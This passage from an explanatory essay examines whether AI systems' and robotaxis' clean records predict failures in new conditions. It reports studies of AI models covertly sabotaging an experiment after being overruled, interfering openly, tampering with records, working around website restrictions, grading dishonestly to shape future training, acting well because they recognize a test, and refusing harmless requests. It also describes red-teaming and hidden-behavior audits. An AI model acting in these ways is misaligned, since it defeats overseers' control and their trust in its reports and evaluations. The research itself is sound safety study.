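| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Someone who knew only the Phoenix rate could have predicted the rate in each of the other cities to within a factor of about 1.5, although the human rates differ more than threefold.

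Serious crashes are rarer, so the record is less informative about them. Waymo had none in Los Angeles or Atlanta. By the rule of three, its rate in Los Angeles is below about 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta the limit is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering Waymo's Atlanta miles without a serious crash.

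These are Waymo's own figures, and the company acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. Waymo has to report even minor contact to the government, while the human figures come from police records, which miss many crashes. The company corrects for the missing crashes in the injury figures but not in the serious-injury figures, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are in the latter. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article covering the first 56.7 million miles, sorted the crashes into eleven types. In Waymo's newer figures, the advantage varies widely between types. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, whoever was at fault.

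### School buses

A crash record can leave out some of the things a car does wrong. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains how this started.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. It caused no such trouble until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move it on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

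The failure therefore required both a stopped school bus and the new software. Waymo's earlier miles came from a system that did not yet have the fault, and counting only crashes in the later miles would not have revealed it, because none of these incidents led to a collision. Waymo knew of 12 police citations between September 25 and November 14. It corrected the software on all 3,067 affected cars by November 17 and filed a recall in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and that it declined to suspend service in school districts.

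The incidents continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19. Five of them happened after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that updates were in place or coming. Some of the cars in those five incidents may still have had the old software, since the update didn't reach every car until November 17. But by late January the count was 23, and the district's spokesperson, quoted in Education Week (2026), said the violations had continued after the recall.

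At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. Fixing one cause of a failure does not prevent the same failure from another cause, and testing only the corrected software would not have revealed the remote assistant's error.

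On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix. The rate could still have fallen, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period afterward may have been much longer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo has had no citations since March and that the agency has not released the total number of incidents. Outsiders can't calculate a rate without that total and the number of school buses the cars met.

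### A third of a city without power

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Some Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights and stayed there, a few in the middle of intersections (Fortune, 2025). Waymo suspended its service.

Before the power outage, Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and occasionally to ask for confirmation before crossing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The company counted 7,000 dark signals that its cars handled successfully during the outage. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of failed signals.

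The new condition was that so many signals failed at once. Staff can quickly answer a car that requests help at a single failed light, but if lights fail across a third of the city, many cars may request help at once and have to wait for the same staff. A log that described each crossing separately, as "dark signal, light traffic", would not show this difference, so a manager could calculate from it that the outage contained nothing new. Waymo told Reuters that its confirmation procedure dated from early deployment and that the company was now refining it to match its current scale.

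Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving cars, told Reuters (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2025) that the same failure would have been a problem in an earthquake. He and another specialist, Missy Cummings, think operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Their proposal treats fleet size as a condition in its own right. A record from a hundred cars may be weak evidence of how ten thousand would perform, even if each car drives exactly as before.

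### Replaying old conversations with a new model

AI developers have a better opportunity to test their predictions, because they release new models every few months and have records of how people used the last one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI uses those records. The researchers randomly sample conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades these replies, and the share graded bad is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

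For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of behavior. Eleven concerned content: harassment, hate, extremism, sexual content, sexual content about minors, self-harm, graphic violence, help with violent crime, help with other crime, support for delusions and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly about honesty:

- making up facts
- hiding uncertainty
- misreporting what a tool had returned
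- claiming to have finished work that was not done
- claiming to be working in the background
- claiming personal experience of the physical world
- asking for needless confirmation
- using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web
- remarking in its reasoning that it was being tested.

The table gives some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
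|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Browser as calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes, though there were only 13 to test it on. These were cases, over three releases, in which the rate of some type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations gave the right direction in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, gave the right direction in 7 (54%). Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the replayed conversations were right in 20 and the usual test in 16.

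Three of the six misses from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the predicted change was zero each time. In real use, the rate of extremist content rose about 18-fold with one release, fell by more than half with the next and then rose more than fivefold, but it stayed below 5 in 100,000 throughout.

On average, the simulation was about as accurate as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had predicted, before looking at the outcomes, that their method would do better. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviors. These included 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. For behaviors whose rates hardly changed, the simulation mostly added errors.

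The researchers filed their first forecasts before the release. Afterward, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts without looking at the outcomes. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the method, though OpenAI did not have the revised forecasts when it decided to release the model.

### A 21-fold miss

The largest error was in predicting how often the browser would be used as a calculator. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using the old rate of 11.0 as the prediction would have been off by a factor of only about three.

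Most of the large errors remained when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the simulation, so changes in what users asked probably don't explain them. In this test, the questions were the same as in real use and only the technical environment differed. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviors would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the errors arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the system that serves users, a problem they say they have since corrected.

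The condition that mattered was therefore missing from the text of the conversations, so comparing only the old and new questions would have revealed little cause for concern. The problem is harder for agents, because their work depends on files, websites and other programs whose state nobody can fully restore. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on coding work by OpenAI's employees, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. When this simulator had a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a model that tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance.

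Replayed real conversations are also harder than ordinary tests for a model to recognize as tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. In OpenAI's study, a detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the sessions from each ordinary test as tests, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of those from real use.

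### What a million conversations can miss

Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a disaster that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. Their search for new kinds of misbehavior is less sensitive. If their audit detects any new kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, as they assume, they could rule out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. A new kind slightly rarer than that could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion conversations.

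Larger samples would help predict rare failures, but not failures that need a tool or power the old model didn't have. If no past user could ask the model to move money, no replayed conversation will contain that request. The researchers say their results don't provide evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. They also left out business customers, programmers' direct access to the model, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to ordinary chat.

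### Learning from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that aims to predict failures too rare to appear in any test. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so you can't tell from one good answer whether a bad one was nearly impossible or fairly likely. The method therefore estimates the probability of a bad answer to each test query and looks at how that probability grows among the riskiest queries.

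Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 test queries have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1 in 100 chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². The exponent has halved as the queries became ten times as rare. The method assumes that this pattern continues:

| Riskiest queries | Chance of a bad answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | measured |
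| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32% | forecast |

In this invented example, a tester who asked each of 1,000 queries once would have about a 98% chance of seeing only good answers. Users who sent 100,000 such queries would almost certainly receive at least one bad answer.

Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries, on a scale where this pattern is a straight line. In tests on requests for dangerous information, they used at most 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

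The calculation assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues made that assumption to isolate the effect of scale, but the method also needs it, because the line describes how risk grows among queries like those tested and may differ for other queries. They note that trial use by real customers can reduce the difference between test and later queries but can't account for changes in use over time. The method would not work for the refund agent. The agent has no chance of skipping the check on a small refund, so its 500 small refunds contain no near misses from which to draw a line.

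Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can fail even when the distribution of inputs stays the same. In one experiment, a program must cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. A test set of 96 layouts usually contains none of these, while a later set of 1,920 contains about three. The forecast then reflects only the ordinary layouts and underestimates the risk. They add that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no method can predict the rare failures from the common inputs alone.

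They found the same error with real prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that were marked as toxic. For these prompts, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, and by a factor of about 60 in an example they chose to show a large error.

Their remedy is to retrain the model until its riskiest cases follow the line. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 on the grid. The researchers had designed both tasks so that the original forecast would usually fail. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of about three. Without a safeguard, training in the password game improved the forecast but raised the highest chance of a leak from about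 11% to over 50%. The training also needs examples of the rare cases, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of input that nobody has thought to include.

### Agents that run into a restriction

Forecasts based on chat cover little of what agents do. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. The models had live internet access, and in most cases they worked around a restriction when they should have stopped.

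The refund agent may have handled 500 claims without ever finding that it lacked permission to open an invoice. To predict how often an agent will work around such an obstacle, a company would need to count both the times it stopped at one and the times it worked around one.

### When past use predicts well

Records of past use predict a behavior best when it is common and the new conditions resemble the old ones. GPT-5.2 made up facts in about 268 of 100,000 replies, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about 27 cases, enough for a rough estimate. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, none of the 20 rates OpenAI tracked changed by more than about a factor of six. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was similarly stable from city to city.

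For common behaviors, moderate differences in conditions cause moderate errors. When OpenAI's researchers repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent conversations to a factor of 2.44. A company without access to a developer's private data could still learn from public conversations roughly which misbehaviors to expect. Even recent data has limits, because the rate of a typical misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may have come from adjustments OpenAI made while the model was in use.

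Faults with a trigger don't get gradually worse as conditions change, so small errors in earlier forecasts don't show that the next one will be accurate. Ariane 5's guidance worked normally until a number passed a limit. In several of these cases, the people relying on the record also hadn't thought to compare the condition that mattered. OpenAI's researchers had the right conversations but the wrong software around them, and Waymo had experience with dark traffic signals but not with thousands at once. The calculation that applies a car's winter record to summer has the same weakness, because it depends on someone's belief about which differences matter.

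These cases can't show how often systems with good records fail in new conditions. Investigators write reports when a rocket explodes, but not when reused software works. The researchers scored their GPT-5.4 forecasts whether or not they were accurate, but those forecasts cover only one company's chat models over a few months. Estimating the failure rate would require companies to write down what they expect before each move to new conditions and publish the results even when nothing goes wrong.

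## What does a deliberate search for triggers add to a clean record?

A company's testers can search for triggers deliberately instead of waiting for one to turn up in ordinary work. A good search that finds nothing can be stronger evidence against a fault than thousands of ordinary clean tasks. How strong it is depends on how likely the search was to expose the fault if there was one.

### What a failed search is worth

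Testers who try to make an AI system misbehave call this red-teaming, and the simplest way to do it is to send the system a fixed list of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what a clean result on such a list is worth. One widely used list, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model answers all of them safely, and the question is whether it gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time or only 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is

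(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77.

Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 44%. The list is much more useful for distinguishing between rates when faults are common. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07.

A skilled team that adapts its attempts to the model's replies can do better still. In Kaur's example, a campaign of this kind succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. It therefore fails against 10% of the unsafe models and 90% of the safe ones, so one failed campaign gives a ratio of

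0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9.

A tester comparing 0.1% with 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reach the same ratio. Kaur chose the 90% and 10% figures to show how the calculation works, and they don't describe any real team.

The manager of the refund agent still faced a 5.3% chance that the agent had the triggered fault, and no number of small refunds could reduce it. One campaign of this quality that found no trigger would cut that chance to about 0.6%.

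But the campaign helps only if its tests can reach the trigger. If the testers try angry emails, foreign currencies and missing pages but never a claim above $100,000, they are certain to find nothing, whether the agent is sound or faulty. The ratio is then 1, and the manager's probability that the agent is faulty stays at 5.3%, even after a month of inventive testing.

A search can also be uninformative because it succeeds too easily. If a method draws harmful output from 90% of models whether they are safe or not, its failure against one model is no evidence about whether that model is safe. Even if the rates are 90% for unsafe models and 85% for safe ones, five separate failed campaigns give a ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than a single failure of the better method. Red teams usually report how often their attacks succeed, but that figure alone isn't enough to judge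 how strongly a failure would suggest that a model is safe.

The number of attempts is easy to overstate. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different tester to start again without the first tester's notes. Kaur thinks miscounting trials is the most likely way to abuse the method. Fixed lists have a similar problem because many of their prompts are alike. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a family, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

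### How good is the search?

Testers can find out how often a search succeeds by trying it on a model with a known fault. Medical researchers call this a positive control. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches find the fault.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models for this purpose. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't admit to it when asked. An automated investigator's success varied greatly with how the model had learned the behavior. Models that had learned it from invented documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Stronger training against confessing also made the search harder. A team that tests its search on the easier models will therefore put too much trust in a search that finds nothing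 in a harder one.

The controls need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models before using them. Each had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven passed. If a search had found nothing in one of the other six, the search might not have been at fault.

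The researchers' own search method worked on all seven models. That is encouraging, but a method that catches 65% of such models would still have about a 5% chance of catching all seven. The screening also removed the models with weak or unreliable faults, which are probably the hardest to catch.

Repeating a search helps less than it seems to, because each repetition may miss the same triggers. Suppose a method never raises a false alarm and finds the refund agent's fault 90% of the time when it can reach the trigger. Suppose also that the manager thinks there is a one in five chance that it can't reach the trigger, perhaps because its test system rejects claims above $50,000. The table gives the chance that the agent has the fault after several searches find nothing.

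| Failed searches | Method can reach the trigger | One in five chance that it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 0.55% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 1.1% |
| 5 | practically 0 | 1.1% |

The figure in the last column never falls below 1.1%, because repeating the same method can't rule out a trigger that the method is unable to detect. To lower it further, the manager needs a different method or a direct check that the test system accepts large claims.

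Anthropic makes a weaker claim about triggered faults than about pervasive ones. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to be present and unknown. For severe misalignment that depends on context, it argues only that the expected harm is low. The report lists as a limitation the possibility that some context-dependent forms are harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

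### Letting failures guide the search

Murray and colleagues designed their automated search, which found a Claude model denying a correct sum, to look for triggers that nobody had guessed. The search starts from a long list of features a prompt can have, such as "is in Russian" or "restricts the format of the answer". It picks up to five features at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. The tested model answers, and another model scores how badly the answer fits the request. In the next round, the search more often picks features from the prompts that got the worst answers.

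Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel for 5 to 15 rounds, and each search generated 360 prompts per round, for a total of tens of thousands of prompts. They then took the 75 top-scoring results for each model and type of failure. The table shows what share of those 75 were real failures for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Answering with unneeded code | Ignoring the user's distress or other needs |
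|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 28% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 12% | 88% |

The 100% for Haiku means that it wrongly refused all of the 75 worst prompts. It could still answer most harmless requests, and someone who used it every day might seldom see an unwarranted refusal.

But the failures were repeatable. The researchers took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt in 20 ways, and asked for 100 answers to each version. Apart from a search for unneeded mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. Testers can therefore study a trigger of this type repeatedly once a search has found it.

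A zero in the table is less informative, because the search can miss a failure that the researchers know exists. GPT-5.1 has 0% for unneeded code, yet the same paper shows it responding to a list of plans for sunny, rainy and snowy days with a short Python program.

Murray and colleagues tested their explanation that accidental patterns in the training data cause such failures on one failure in Tülu 3. About 250 of the model's training examples reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also rejected true claims, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers trained models with fewer of the examples rejecting false claims, or with added examples confirming true ones, the models denied true claims less often. This is good evidence of the cause in one open model and makes a similar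 cause plausible in the other models, whose training data are not public.

This kind of search works best when a fault gets worse gradually as prompts approach the trigger, so that a prompt close to it already draws a slightly bad answer. The refund agent shows no such signs below $100,000. Suppose the list had 1,000 features and the trigger required two of them together, with no effect from either alone. The first round of 15 searches would produce 5,400 prompts, and there would be only about a 10% chance that any of them contained both features. Until one did, the later rounds would have no bad answer to build on.

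### Covert sabotage in staged workplaces

The search for chat failures used single questions and answers, but an agent's trigger may be a whole situation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated workplaces that researchers, including some at Anthropic, built to see whether agents would do serious harm. In one, the agent works on an AI research project and learns from old messages that it had objected to an experiment and been overruled. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and another model sorted the results. A run counted as covert sabotage if the agent secretly changed the work and presented it as legitimate.

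Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20. The other ten models never did in a total of 200 runs. But many of them interfered openly, blocking or changing the experiment without permission and telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did this in 13 of 20 runs. A model can therefore have a clean record for covert sabotage and still not follow instructions.

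For a single model, 0 out of 20 is weak evidence. Lynch and colleagues report 95% ranges by a standard method named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. When there are no events in *n* runs, its upper limit is

1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²),

which is about 16% for 20 runs. The rule of three gives nearly the same limit, 15%. A model that sabotaged one run in ten would have about a 12% chance of getting through all 20 without doing so.

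Applying the rule of three to all 200 runs of the ten clean models gives a limit of 1.5% on the average of their sabotage rates. One model's rate could be much higher. If nine of them never sabotaged the work and the tenth did so 14% of the time, the average would be 1.4%, within the limit. A company that plans to use the tenth model has only 20 runs of evidence about it. The pooled result does rule out some possibilities, such as all ten models having a rate of 10%.

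A second scenario shows how little a clean result in one situation can mean for another. The agent works for the founder of a failing company, who wants to hide a payment from investors. The researchers counted how often the agent altered company records in a way that could conceal the evidence.

| Model | Covert sabotage | Record tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
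| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

DeepSeek V4 had a clean record in the first scenario and failed every time in the second. The behaviors also differed, since the founder asked for the tampering but nobody asked for the sabotage.

The researchers developed the sabotage scenario by trying many versions, mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and keeping what produced striking failures, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. A high rate for Gemini partly reflects that effort. A low rate for a model they didn't tune the scenario to may only mean that they never found a version that would make it fail. They warn against using the results to rank models.

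The models may also have noticed that the situation was staged. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, which it did more often than any other model. It sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion made little visible difference, though 20 runs are too few to rule out a real effect.

The 11 runs do establish that the fault exists and is not rare in that situation, and no amount of clean office work could change that. In the earlier formula for the expected slip rate, 55% is an estimate of *r*, the rate when the trigger is present. Nobody has estimated *q*, the share of real work that resembles the scenario.

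### Finding out what the trigger was

A failure in a long simulation could have many causes. Testers can isolate one by changing a single condition and holding everything else constant. Lynch and colleagues did this after noticing that Claude models sometimes gave wrong grades to other models' work.

Each grader saw 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and was asked whether the model had complied. The right answer was always no. One version of the prompt added that developers would use transcripts marked as non-compliant to discourage such behavior in future models. A second version said they would use the transcripts marked as compliant instead, so a wrong answer would discourage the refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74.4% of the time with the first version and 3.3% with the second.

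The transcripts were identical, so the stated use of the grade caused the difference. The graders' written reasoning supports this: several objected that a truthful grade would train good conduct out of future models. A company that had checked the grader only on work without such consequences could have had a nearly clean record and no reason to suspect that the grades depended on how they would be used.

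The choice of cases also matters, because the researchers picked transcripts about surveillance and AI welfare, topics that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Other companies' models had low error rates in this test, but the researchers note that this doesn't show those models would grade honestly when their own concerns were involved.

### Coverage maps

Testers of computer chips and self-driving cars often plan tests with a **coverage map**, a grid that has one box for each combination of conditions and records how many tests fall into it. For the refund agent, the manager might use three sizes of refund, two currencies, short and long files, and calm or impatient suppliers, which makes 24 boxes. All 500 past refunds were below $1,000, so they all fall in the smallest size and can fill at most eight boxes. The map shows that at least 16 boxes are empty, which a total of "500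 clean refunds" does not.

Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test. But a trigger may need only one or two of the conditions, and six well-chosen tests are enough to cover every combination of settings for any two. If such a trigger always causes a slip, at least one of the six tests will reveal it, whereas thousands of ordinary tasks might not. The six tests can miss a trigger that needs three conditions, because three conditions have eight combinations and six tests can't include them all.

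A full box can be misleading. If the agent slips on a tenth of the claims in a box, one test there will usually come back clean. The boxes may also be too broad, as a single box for dark traffic signals would have been before the San Francisco power outage.

The map contains only conditions that someone has thought of, so testers should add to it whenever a search finds a new trigger. Ozer and Nti's experiments suggest adding a box for conflicting instructions, and the grading experiment suggests adding one for what the agent believes will happen to its work.

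### Testing risky conditions more often

Once testers have a list of conditions, they can make the risky ones a larger share of the tests than they are of ordinary tasks. Suppose 1 refund in 10,000 is above $100,000, and a faulty agent mishandles a tenth of those. Testers would need about 300,000 clean ordinary tasks to bring the likelihood ratio down to 0.05, but only about 60 clean tests if half of the test refunds were above $100,000.

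The results need converting before anyone can use them as a forecast. Suppose the manager tests 30 large claims and 30 small ones, and the agent mishandles three of the large ones. It has failed 5% of its tests, but its estimated slip rate in use is only 1 in 100,000, because it mishandled a tenth of the large claims and only 1 in 10,000 claims in use is large. The manager can make this correction because she knows the share of large claims both in the tests and in use. The same weighting is used to apply an old record to a new mix of tasks. Nobody can make the correction for the sabotage scenario, because its share of cases in use is unknown.

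The 60 heavily weighted tests would be a poor check for a diffuse fault, since they include only 30 small claims. The ordinary record of 500 small refunds already covers that possibility, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other. Testers also still have to guess which conditions are risky, and a wrong guess leaves the fault hidden.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine the numbers a model computes as well as its behavior. This can let them test conditions that they can't stage from outside. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

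Anthropic's researchers identified a pattern of internal activity linked to recognizing a test. When they subtracted it while the model worked, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8%. The clean result had depended on the model recognizing the test, which it did throughout the record but might not do in use. The 8% isn't the rate in use either, because the tests were designed to bring out bad behavior and the researchers had altered the model's internal activity.

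Newer tools turn a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. A close reconstruction implies that the description captured much of the information. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI investigators with the tool were also better than those without it at finding the fault in a deliberately misaligned model. But the training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a plausible description can still be wrong.

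Anthropic has moved much of its research in this direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team now focuses more on work that can improve safety within about 18 months, and less on fully explaining how models work. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Anthropic already runs monitors based on internal activity, but the team considers them not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

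These tools have a further difficulty with triggered faults because they read what happens inside a model while it handles a particular input. When the refund agent reads an $800 claim, its exception for large sums may play no part in the computation, so the tools can't detect it. A staged claim for $150,000 would be more useful, though someone still has to think of staging it. The internal activity might then show whether the agent was really comparing the invoice or only opening it, which its visible actions don't reveal.

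## How strong must a record be before high-stakes use?

After 500 clean small refunds, the manager still thought there was a 5.3% chance that the agent would mishandle any refund above $100,000. The manager has to decide whether that chance is low enough to give the agent the large accounts. The company could make a mistake by trusting a faulty agent or by turning away a sound one. **Inductive risk** is the risk of harm from such mistakes, that is, from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

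### Rudner and Jeffrey

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that nobody can decide how much evidence is enough without judging how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We should be much surer about the drug, because people could die if we were wrong. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists were before the first atomic test that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

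The rule of three involves the same choice. At 95% confidence, 500 clean refunds put the slip rate on small refunds below 0.6%, but at 99% confidence, only below about 0.9%. The record doesn't determine which confidence level to use, and Rudner thought it should depend on how serious a mistake would be.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose tests on a sample suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe, the standard of proof will be wrong for at least one of them, but both can use a probability. An evaluator who certifies the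 refund agent as "safe" has the same problem, because one company may use it for $50 refunds and another for $5 million ones.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability still accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability is right. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. The objection applies to the refund agent because someone had to decide that 5% was a reasonable starting probability for the triggered fault.

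According to *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000), the philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term "inductive risk" in 1965 and accepted part of each position. Hempel held that value judgments are never evidence for or against a hypothesis. The prospect of losing $150,000 doesn't make the agent any more or less likely to have a fault. But a rule for accepting hypotheses can lead someone to accept or reject a hypothesis that is either true or false. Hempel argued that we can't judge whether the rule is adequate until we have decided how good or bad each of those four outcomes would be.

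### Judgments made before the final number

Douglas argued that inductive risk enters research long before anyone accepts a conclusion. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a pollutant. Pathologists re-examined the rat liver slides in 1980 and 1990, and the tumor counts differed. In 1990 seven pathologists could not readily agree on how to classify the growths, so they took a majority vote.

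If pathologists treat every borderline growth as harmless, they will probably miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Counting every borderline growth as cancer may lead to needless rules that burden industry. Officials who see only the totals can't tell whether the pathologists tended to call borderline growths harmless or cancerous.

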